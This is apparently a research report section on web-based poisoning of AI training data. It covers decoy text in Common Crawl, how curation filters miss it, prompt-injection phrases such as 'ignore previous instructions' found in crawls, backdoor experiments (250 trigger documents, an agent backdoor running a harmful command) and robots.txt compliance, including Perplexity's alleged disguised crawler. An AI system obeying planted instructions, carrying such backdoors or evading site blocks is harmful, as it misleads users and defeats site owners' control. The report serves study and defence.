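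Hostile poisoning has already misled a chatbot without pages tailored to crawlers. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search results included a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President J.D. Vance. Members of a Reddit group that invents misinformation for AI systems had been posting that Vance had died of the disease, and the AI apparently combined their story with other sources. Anyone could have read those posts and seen that they were false.

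The known cases come mainly from people who wanted publicity. TIME needed advertisers, and Poison Fountain needed site owners to join. A covert attacker needs neither, and could hide the false page from tests like Schmalbach's by checking each visitor's IP address. The lack of a confirmed covert attack is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The public cases also do not show how common the practice is. Zhang and colleagues identified 3,312 posts describing some action against AI among 931,640 Reddit posts about AI, and 151 of those concerned data poisoning, but these figures count posts rather than websites. The developer of Poison Fountain wrote more than half of the posts in the project's forum, which suggests that a few enthusiasts can make a tool look more widely used than it is.

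Claims about effects are weaker still. Travers likens advertising aimed at bots to a motorway billboard, because the advertiser knows that traffic passed but cannot prove who bought something as a result. In Poison Fountain's forum, 39.5% of the threads contain a claim that the poisoning works and 16.3% contain doubts. Site owners' logs cannot show whether it works, because they record nothing after the crawler's visit.

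## Decoy text found in crawl archives and training corpora

Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's archive for decoys, the generated text that tarpits and Poison Fountain serve to crawlers, and found several thousand decoy documents. They then ran samples through the filters that turn raw crawls into corpora, and searched one released corpus, where they found one decoy document.

They used Common Crawl because its archive is public and corpus builders rely on it. According to Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*, developers used Common Crawl to train at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023.

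### From the server to the archive

The researchers started with Reddit, where toolmakers announce their programs and some users say where they run them. They collected 173 candidate web addresses from posts and comments there. Removing news links, code repositories and similar links left eight addresses where someone had publicly offered generated text. The researchers looked up all eight in Common Crawl's index and read every stored page, since a site can appear in the index even if it never sent CCBot a decoy. Three of the eight had supplied decoys to the monthly crawls from January to June 2026.

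| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Public Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain's own server | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

Of the other five sites, one blocked AI crawlers, one sent only rate-limit messages, one served ordinary blog posts, and one assembled its text with scripts, so CCBot got an empty page. Common Crawl had no record of the fifth, an independent site that had joined Poison Fountain.

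The makers of the tools run all three sources in the table, so the study has no example of another site owner's decoys reaching the archive. Most of the 564 documents come from the Nepenthes maze and Poison Fountain's server, which answer any visitor, so they are not tailored pages.

In Common Crawl, the researchers found 4,353 distinct decoy documents from two websites run by iocaine's developer, one for documentation and one for source code. That is nearly eight times as many as from the other three sources combined. The researchers left these out of the main count because nobody in their Reddit data had disclosed the two sites. People can read iocaine's documentation normally, so CCBot probably received pages that human visitors did not, although the researchers don't report comparing the decoys with what a browser receives.

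All these numbers are tiny compared with the archive. Common Crawl collected 2.17 billion pages in its September 2026 crawl alone. But commercial crawlers may take in far more decoys than CCBot. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website for an invented company, with practically endless generated pages and no limits on crawlers. The site answered a billion requests in five months. GPTBot made 151 million of them, ClaudeBot 63 million and Meta-ExternalAgent 33 million. Silvers attributes another 248 million to Alibaba, whose crawler presented itself as Chrome. These counts are evidence that training crawlers will fetch decoys in bulk, but only the companies know how many pages they kept.

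### Text that changes with every request

Removing exact duplicates works well against generated pages only when the generator often repeats itself. The blogger's tarpit reuses a small pool of pages, one of which CCBot collected under 13 different addresses, and this step reduced its 179 captures to 55 documents. It removed only 16 of the 525 captures from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain, because Nepenthes gives each address its own text and Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request.

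Constant regeneration also defeats fingerprinting, in which an investigator searches other text for a distinctive phrase from a known decoy, such as the name of the invented baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros. When Zhang and colleagues examined their 2,000 Poison Fountain documents, every error they had confirmed appeared exactly once, so a search for one of these errors can find only the document it came from. The phrases that did recur were licence notices, real function names and other genuine material that the tool reuses, and finding those in a corpus does not show that it contains decoy text.

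The researchers also tried to detect invented names in code by checking names against those in a large sample of real programs. Their software wrongly flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in a second sample, because a real name missing from the first sample looks the same as an invented one.

They therefore relied on Common Crawl's records of where and when it had collected each page. This method works only if the investigator already knows the source. When an ordinary website forwards CCBot's request to Poison Fountain, CCBot receives the document from that website, so the archive lists it under that website's address.

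### Survival through the filters

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four published curation pipelines to find out how much of the text would reach a corpus. Three of them, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, produce English text corpora from Common Crawl. The fourth prepared the training code for StarCoder2, a model that writes programs. The researchers ran about 970 to 2,000 documents of each kind through the matching pipelines. The table shows the percentage that passed through.

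| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline | StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 | – |
| Nepenthes text | 5.6–6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 | – |
| Iocaine text | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 | – |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Raw pages that passed the English filter | 33.2 | 46.8 | – | – |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Poison Fountain code | – | – | – | 93.6 |
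| Raw code from GitHub | – | – | – | 95.0 |

Poison Fountain's prose passed FineWeb's filters less than half as often as raw English web pages did, and passed C4's about equally often. It passed both more often than the raw pages as a whole, because the pipelines keep only English and just 28.1% of those pages were in English. DCLM-baseline kept only 1.2% of a sample that had already passed FineWeb's filters, so the low share of Poison Fountain's prose that it kept is not evidence that it detects poisoned text.

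The result is starker for code, where StarCoder2's pipeline kept poisoned code at nearly the same rate as real code. Filtering also barely changed the share of defective code documents, which was 66.5% before and 65.2% after in the sample that the researchers checked by hand. However, StarCoder2's builders took their code from public repositories, not web pages, so poisoned code would reach this pipeline only if someone uploaded it to a repository. At least one other tool already does this automatically.

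Filtering results for the copies that CCBot had stored were similar to those for the fresh samples. All ten archived code documents from Poison Fountain passed StarCoder2's filters, and between 3.0 and 6.1% of the archived Nepenthes pages passed the text pipelines. Far more documents from the blogger's tarpit passed, 69.1% through FineWeb and 63.6% through C4. Its text was as meaningless as that of Nepenthes, and the researchers traced the difference to page format in further tests.

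All four pipelines are public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use their own filters, which may be stricter, and nobody outside those companies has tested them on this text.

### Why the filters miss errors

The filters and classifiers in these pipelines measure the form of a document and don't check whether the things it describes exist. One Poison Fountain document describes a feature of Python 3.20, a version that does not exist, in a sentence with the same form as thousands of true ones.

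The poisoned code is also well formed, with 99.7% of files following the grammar of their programming language. Only 3.0% called a software library that the researchers could not find, compared with 10.0% in The Stack, a curated collection of real code. Most of the defects were in the logic, which can be wrong even when the grammar is correct.

A single rule about format accounted for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain prose that the text pipelines removed, and it removed an even larger share of the real manuals that this prose imitates. The pipelines did not remove the prose because of its errors. FineWeb's pipeline kept 27 of the 158 prose documents that the researchers had checked by hand, and 23 of those 27 contained errors. The share with errors was 70% before filtering and 85% after, but the sample is too small to show that filtering made the data worse.

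Classifiers trained to recognize good text did no better. One that rates educational value gave Poison Fountain's prose a slightly higher average score than FineWeb's own documents. When the researchers ran DCLM-baseline's classifier without the steps that normally come before it, it accepted 42.6% of the poisoned prose and 89.7% of iocaine's output, but only 11.2% of English pages from the raw crawl. The pipeline therefore relies on those earlier steps to keep much of this text out.

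Another possible test is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity filter rejected about 99% of Nepenthes pages after the researchers stripped out the markup, since nonsense is hard to predict. The published pipelines don't include such a filter, and it would not help against Poison Fountain, whose prose was more predictable than real web text.

Filtering pipelines also barely distinguish clean text from poison that is known to work. Zhang and colleagues took three sets of poisoned documents that had changed a model's behaviour in earlier research, and paired each document with its clean original. The pipelines kept the two versions at rates that never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Graf and colleagues found much the same with comments on web pages. Their filters kept 7.2% of pages with the original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted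 ones, a difference they do not consider significant.

Some corpus builders also have a language model rewrite documents before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed crude attacks such as strings of gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims about companies and products. Accurate paraphrasing normally preserves the false claims in a document along with the rest of its meaning.

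A language model could instead check each document for errors. Zhang and colleagues tested six models on the 322 documents they had checked by hand. The best model's agreement with the human verdicts was 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the human annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models missed many faults that a reader could find only by following the whole document. The six included GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2, which are much weaker than the best current models, so a stronger checker might close much of the gap. It would still have to read billions of pages, and it could not verify facts that appear on only one site.

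### One page in FineWeb

Passing a rebuilt pipeline is only indirect evidence that a decoy would enter a real corpus, so the researchers also searched FineWeb itself. The released version they searched ends with Common Crawl's June 2025 crawl, before Poison Fountain existed. Of the three sources in the main count, only the Nepenthes maze could have contributed text to that version. CCBot had captured 53 of the maze's pages in four crawls during 2025.

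The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb that came from two of those crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the maze. It contains the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch" and more text like it, but FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence. The page's timestamp matches Common Crawl's record to the second, so both copies came from the same visit.

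One page is about what the rebuilt pipeline predicts. It kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages, and the crawl in question had captured 34 of them:

34 × 0.030 ≈ 1

This agreement supports the survival rates for FineWeb, at least for the kind of text Nepenthes generates. It is not evidence that such text harms models. A single page of nonsense is unlikely to affect a model that learns from hundreds of millions of documents, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of the text they collected.

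### Instructions to AI systems in Common Crawl

Common Crawl also contains many pages with instructions for AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They reviewed the 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 as prompt injections, on 9,676 pages from 285 hosts. The rest were mostly tutorials, news and other writing about such attacks.

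The researchers added about 3,300 instructions they found through two services that scan the internet. In the combined set, more than half of the instructions were meant to make an AI system produce garbage, and about a quarter were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text. Roughly a tenth promoted a product, a website or a person. About 70% were in places that a browser does not display, such as HTML comments.

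A site may send hidden text of this kind to every visitor or only to some, and the archive alone cannot show which. Many of the instructions would also never reach a corpus, because text extraction works on the page. In the Common Crawl data, 5,408 of them were in HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends before the page.

In April 2026, Google reported a similar search of several Common Crawl archives. One page it found tries to lure AI systems to a second page that never finishes loading. Instructions that Google classified as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although Google gives no totals and describes most attempts as unsophisticated. Both searches relied on familiar phrases, so neither could find ordinary false statements.

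Sites also send CCBot special responses that are harmless. IETF's *Web Crawl Refusals* examines refusal messages in a late 2023 crawl from sites whose robots.txt files did not disallow CCBot. These messages came with error codes, so they are easy to separate from ordinary pages.

Ordinary advertisements rarely reach Common Crawl's archive. Graf and colleagues found that scripts usually load them after the page has arrived, so CCBot stores only empty slots. TIME puts its advertisements for AI crawlers in the Markdown text itself, so they don't need scripts to load.

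### Filtering by source

Corpus builders can exclude pages by source when they cannot judge whether the pages are true. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes this approach for a multilingual model. Its developers excluded a list of domains that included the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites that spread Russian propaganda. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently intended more for training data than for human readers. The developers know of no earlier language model whose builders filtered out propaganda in this way.

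Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for decoys. On Reddit, toolmakers and users had disclosed all three sources in the main count, so a corpus builder who followed those discussions could have blocked them. Blocking works only after someone has exposed the source. VIGINUM, a French government agency, had to uncover the Pravda network before anyone could list it. Nobody would list the website of a respectable lighthouse museum, so if an intruder made that site show a false paragraph only to CCBot, this defence would miss it.

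## Training experiments on how much poisoned text matters

Researchers test what a model learns from decoys by adding poisoned documents to a corpus, training a model on it and testing the result, because finding decoys in a corpus does not show their effect on a model. In the best-known experiment, models of very different sizes learned the same simple hidden behaviour from about 250 documents, although the largest model's corpus was more than 20 times the size of the smallest one's. A more complicated behaviour required far more documents. False claims about the world have had less consistent effects, and models also train on true claims that contradict them.

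### A trigger and 250 documents

Many of these experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger, such as a rare string of characters. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that made models write gibberish after a trigger. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random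 through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount of text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers then had each model continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

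The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The smallest model's usual corpus had 12 billion tokens and the largest model's had 260 billion:

420,000 ÷ 12 billion ≈ 0.0035%

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

Poisoned text made up about one token in 29,000 of the training data for the smallest model and one in 620,000 for the largest. The models also learned the behaviour at similar stages of training, after reading about the same number of poisoned documents. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

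### Fixed number or fixed share

Earlier researchers had usually described the amount of poisoned text as a share of the corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the tokens in most of their experiments and found that 0.001% was enough for a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish. They trained models of five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, all on 100 billion tokens. A given share was therefore always the same number of tokens, so the experiments could not show whether the share or the number mattered.

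An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus would need about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, and more for a larger corpus. If 250 documents are enough regardless of corpus size, a larger corpus makes the attack easier, because it draws on more websites where the attacker could plant them.

Souly and colleagues found further support in two other settings for the idea that poisoning takes a fixed number of examples. They resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, using data with between 0.1% and 5% poison, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the number of harmless examples from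 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

The 250-document figure does not apply to every behaviour. Anthropic describes the result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an AI agent run a harmful command on its user's computer. They found that 250 documents had no effect on models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The counts are not directly comparable, because their documents were much shorter, at roughly 200 tokens each. But 2,500 of them, which contained slightly more text in total than Souly's 250, still had almost no effect. With 50,000 documents, a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.8% of prompts.

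General damage to a model does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text after training on a corpus with a share ε of poison. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a are numbers fitted to the results, which changed with model size and training time. If a corpus doubles while the amount of poison stays the same, ε halves and the damage shrinks. This is bad news for the makers of Iocaine and Poison Fountain, who hope to make models worse in general. The decoy documents found in Common Crawl are a minute share of its billions of pages.

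### When clean text strengthens the poison

Clean text can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request mentioned a user called Michael, and each answer was an obsolete American bird name from 1838. Earlier research had found that training on such answers could make some models write as if they lived in the 19th century. This model did so in only 8.1% of its answers to unrelated questions from Michael. The researchers then added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while it stayed low for other names.

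They explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the request for a bird always appear together, so the model has little reason to connect the old-fashioned answers with the name. The clean examples contain the same request without the name or the old-fashioned answers, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple statistical model gives the strength of the backdoor as

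L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c (unrelated to those in the previous formula) describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. As similar clean examples accumulate, the last term shrinks to zero and L approaches 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share.

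The formula is a simplified hypothesis, and the experiments support it only within limits. Unrelated clean text did not strengthen the backdoor in the bird test. In another test, adding clean data eventually weakened the effect, once the poison was so sparse that many training steps included none. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models and did not test pretraining. Their result still matters to a company that finds suspicious pages in a crawl, because the pages could appear harmless when a test model is trained on them alone but be harmful in the full corpus.

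### False beliefs

The padlock maker wants the model to recommend its padlock to everyone who asks, so it has no use for a trigger. A rare trigger string appears almost nowhere else in a corpus, so nothing contradicts the poison, whereas a false claim about a well-known padlock has to compete with every honest review. The claim's effect may therefore depend on its share of the text about that padlock, which could be high even when its share of the corpus is tiny. *Layer of Truth* (2025) uses this kind of share in experiments that continue a model's training on true and false versions of the same facts, with 10% to 100% of the versions false, and measure which version the model prefers.

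Adding more documents does not always have much effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. The model accepted them at a rate of 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100, and 0.32 with 500.

Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch on text that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so one can work out how much poisoned text it received. The table pairs small and larger models that received similar amounts of poisoned text.

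| Parameters | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens, roughly | Rise in preference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

The shares differ tenfold within each pair, but the effects are similar. This suggests that for preferences, too, the amount of poisoned text matters more than its share of the corpus, although the study covered only three pairs of companies and fairly small models.

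A model that repeats a falsehood may not act on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capital cities, for example that the capital of France is Berlin. When tested directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time. A fixed program then picked the capital from eight cards, using only a model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. It picked the false capital just 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

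Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact charged 24 people over fires they believed were deliberate. After this training, 15 of 36 answers mentioned arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. The answers often repeated the story without the inflated number. However, the posts made up 1.76% of the additional training text, a far larger share than an attacker could expect in a web corpus.

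Even a small amount of false medical information in a popular training dataset can produce models that endanger patients, according to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of a study by Alber and colleagues. Labels may not help much. *Believe It or Not* (2025) added notices to training documents saying that their contents were false, but this weakened the model's belief only in egregious falsehoods. TIME's "sponsored" label might therefore do little to stop a model from learning a bank's claims if the advertisement entered a training corpus.

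### Whether the effect survives later training

After pretraining, companies normally train a model on example conversations, then on comparisons between better and worse replies, and often on tasks with checkable results before releasing it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic training of this kind, but they found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

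Three other studies tested later training with clean examples. The table shows results for models whose pretraining corpus contained 0.1% poison.

| Study | Planted effect | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | No consistent effect |
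| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | False facts and product preferences, no trigger | A measurable bias remained |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company, no trigger | Rise fell from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the largest model |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a rare string | 10.5% of prompts in the largest model |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after ordinary wording | 92.7% of prompts in the largest model |

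Hu and colleagues counted a prompt if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. In a single attempt, the last figure was 50.9%. Later training strengthened this backdoor. The largest model produced the command on 30.2% of prompts before training on example conversations and on 92.0% afterward, apparently because it had learned the format in which users give an agent instructions. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability. Poison written as ordinary prose worked much better than poison written as imitation conversations, which a filter could recognize more easily.

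Model size had opposite effects in the two 2026 studies. The agent backdoor became stronger in larger models, while the preference for a company faded more. The smallest model that Graf and colleagues tested kept about 40% of the effect, but the two largest kept less than 15%. This fading also conflicts with the lasting preferences that Zhang, Rando and colleagues found in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The amount of poison does not explain the conflict, because Graf and colleagues used all of theirs on one pair of companies at a time, while the 2024 study divided its poison among dozens of comparisons. The results may differ partly because the two teams used different data for the later training.

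### From the experiments to the web

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data, and none followed a document from a live website through a crawler, filters and the full training of a model. Graf and colleagues came closest, but they estimated survival through the filters separately from their training runs. Souly's documents contained long stretches of gibberish, which some filters could catch. Hu's documents read like ordinary technical writing, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that public pipelines seldom remove text for being wrong. The largest model in any of the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

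The training results apply equally to tailored and public pages, since a model learns from the stored text however the crawler obtained it, but the number of pages an attacker needs differs. If about 4% of pages survive, as estimated earlier for someone who controls them, an attacker would need about 1.3 million pages for 50,000 to survive. The lighthouse museum's website has far fewer. An intruder could generate them for crawlers alone, as tarpits do, but a small museum that suddenly had a million pages would be easy to notice in a crawl. A false statement about the museum's own history might need far fewer pages, because hardly any others would contradict it, but none of these experiments measured how few would be enough.

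## Declared, signed and anonymous crawling

An AI company could make it much harder for attackers to target its crawlers with tailored pages by making the crawlers look like ordinary readers, but site owners would then lose their main way to refuse those crawlers or slow them down. CDNs and European regulators want crawlers to be more open, and engineers at Cloudflare and Google have drafted a standard for requests that prove who sent them. Sites could use that proof to keep impostors out, but an attacker could also use it to recognize a company's crawler and serve it tailored pages.

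### What declaring gives site owners

A site owner can refuse a particular crawler only if it identifies itself by name. If the lighthouse museum's director wants the museum to appear in ChatGPT's search results but doesn't want its pages used for training, she can disallow GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot. If OpenAI crawled anonymously, she could only write rules that apply to all crawlers. For this reason, Cloudflare asks companies to run a separate bot for each activity. It also asks them to give contact details in case something goes wrong.

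A crawler's declared name also helps site owners manage overload. When GPTBot requests pages too quickly, the server can send it status code 429, "Too Many Requests", and keep serving people normally. An owner who can't tell a crawler from readers may have to slow down everyone on the same network.

Outsiders can also check whether a declared crawler behaves as its operator promised. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced continuous tests of whether verified bots obey robots.txt and respond to code 429, because a proven identity doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Rijo's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) reports that Cloudflare also made refusing AI training the default for ad-funded domains. A month later, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation, shared with Apple, Google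 and Microsoft, and controls that let site owners refuse training while staying in search results.

Many site owners need help to state a preference about crawling. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Cloudflare's *Say it once* (2026) describes a tool that automatically rewrites the file to match the owner's settings for search, agents and training.

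Declaring a crawler's identity can also improve the training data. AI Labyrinth does not serve its decoy pages to verified crawlers, and Anthropic's verified fetcher received most of the pages that sites had refused to an impostor. A company that hides its crawlers may miss real pages and collect decoys meant for scrapers.

### Disclosure duties in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the content used to train them. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission gained the power to fine companies for violations on August 2, 2026.

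The crawling section of the Commission's template for the summary requires a company to give the names or identifiers of its crawlers, their purposes and the period of collection, and to describe how they treat robots.txt, CAPTCHAs and paywalls. The company must also list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content, though the rule is lighter for small companies. Publishing this list creates a security risk. An attacker can see from a server's log that a crawler took a page, but the list can also show that the site was a large source of training data.

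The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, not to circumvent paywalls and similar barriers, and to publish information about their crawlers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

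Neither document explicitly requires a crawler to send its name with every request. But the code refers to the IETF's robots.txt standard, which recommends that a crawler's User-Agent string include the name it looks for in the file. An anonymous crawler could obey the rules addressed to all crawlers without following that recommendation. If a company published a crawler's name in its summary but never sent it to websites, their owners could make little use of the name.

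### Compliance with robots.txt

A crawler's declared identity is less useful to site owners if the crawler ignores their robots.txt rules. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI crawlers obey these rules using two websites, one whose robots.txt file disallowed every crawler and one whose file listed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted between September 2024 and March 2025, and seven of them obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, but it obeyed when the researchers asked ChatGPT to open the sites.

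The crawlers behind apps that other companies had built for ChatGPT did much worse. The researchers identified 23 of them, and 20 never requested robots.txt. A user who thinks they are only using ChatGPT may therefore be using a crawler that OpenAI doesn't run and whose behaviour it doesn't document.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied far more crawlers, using traffic to 36 websites that their university managed. On one busy site, they tried four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The original file allowed almost everything. The second specified a 30-second delay between pages, the third allowed most bots into only one directory, and the fourth disallowed most bots entirely. Googlebot and seven other bots kept their access throughout.

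The researchers scored the waiting rule by the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. They scored the other two rules by the share of requests that went to permitted addresses. Under the full ban, the only permitted address was robots.txt. The table shows some of the scores as percentages.

| Name sent | Wait 30 seconds | One directory only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 97 | 100 | 100 |
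| ClaudeBot | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| GPTBot | 63 | 31 | 100 |
| ChatGPT-User | 91 | 13 | 100 |
| PerplexityBot | 93 | 90 | 20 |
| Applebot | 84 | 44 | 4 |
| Bytespider | 40 | 0 | 3 |
| HeadlessChrome | 4 | 28 | 1 |

Average compliance across bot categories fell from 62% under the waiting rule to 31% under the single-directory rule and 26% under the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. But the waiting rule is a weak test, because it isn't part of the official standard and many bots already waited that long before the rule applied.

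Some of the low scores may also have innocent explanations. GPTBot and ChatGPT-User obeyed the full ban but not the partial one, which could mean they were still using an older copy of the file when the rule changed. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file every week. Applebot's score probably reflects an Apple policy. According to Apple's documentation, if a file has rules for Googlebot but none for Applebot, Applebot follows Googlebot's, and in this experiment Googlebot could go nearly everywhere.

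Impostors may account for some violations, but probably few. The researchers looked for bots that sent at least 90% of their traffic from one network and treated visits from other networks as suspicious. They found 18 such bots, most with fewer than five suspicious visits. Googlebot had 33 out of 9,103. The university's filters had probably removed other impostors before the researchers could count them.

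Neither study could score anonymous crawlers. Bots that Kim and colleagues recognized made 42% of the visits in their data, and the rest came from an unknown mix of people and programs. An AI company with an anonymous crawler would not appear in such a table, however badly the crawler behaved.

### Cloudflare's charge against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of running such a crawler. Some of Cloudflare's customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared crawlers, but found that Perplexity could still describe their pages. Cloudflare then registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all crawlers, blocked Perplexity's declared ones and asked Perplexity about the sites. It reported that the answers included details from the sites.

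According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a second crawler visited the site disguised as Chrome on a Mac. It used addresses outside Perplexity's published list and switched between networks. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared crawler and 3 to 6 million from the disguised one, across tens of thousands of domains. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised crawler too, Perplexity's answers became vaguer and relied on other websites.

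Perplexity first denied the accusation outright. The Deep Dive's *Cloudflare Accuses AI Startup Perplexity of Using ‘Stealth Crawlers’* quotes a spokesman who called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch", said its screenshots showed that Perplexity had accessed no content, and said the crawler "isn't even ours". PC Gamer reports that the company then said Cloudflare might have mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, at most 1.5% of the number Cloudflare had attributed to it.

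That explanation could account for the traffic figures but not for the answers about the new domains. Cloudflare said it had identified the crawler with machine learning and network signals, but outsiders can't check this attribution from its post. The domain test is stronger evidence because Perplexity had no obvious way to learn about those pages without someone opening them. However, Cloudflare, which sells protection against crawlers, ran the test itself.

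Perplexity also made the usual argument for on-demand fetchers, that the rules for crawlers shouldn't apply when a person has asked for the page. Montti's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare Is Blocking Legitimate AI Assistants* reports Perplexity's claim that it neither collects pages in advance nor trains on the ones it opens. This describes Perplexity-User better than PerplexityBot, which builds a search index. Daring Fireball (2025) pointed out that Cloudflare had run the same test on ChatGPT, which also opens pages at a user's request. ChatGPT-User stopped after reading robots.txt, and it also stopped when robots.txt allowed it but Cloudflare showed it a block page. That contrast has since weakened, because OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will follow robots.txt.

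The disguise Cloudflare described would have been a poor defence against tailored pages. If a server refuses Perplexity-User and an unfamiliar copy of Chrome requests the same page moments later, the site's operator has a good clue to who sent it. Cloudflare also says its detection scored all of the disguised traffic as automated. Anyone can see what a chatbot's fetcher looks like by asking the chatbot to open a page on their own website and recording the request. An on-demand fetcher that gives no name stays anonymous only if its addresses and software are common among other visitors.

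### Agents on the user's own computer

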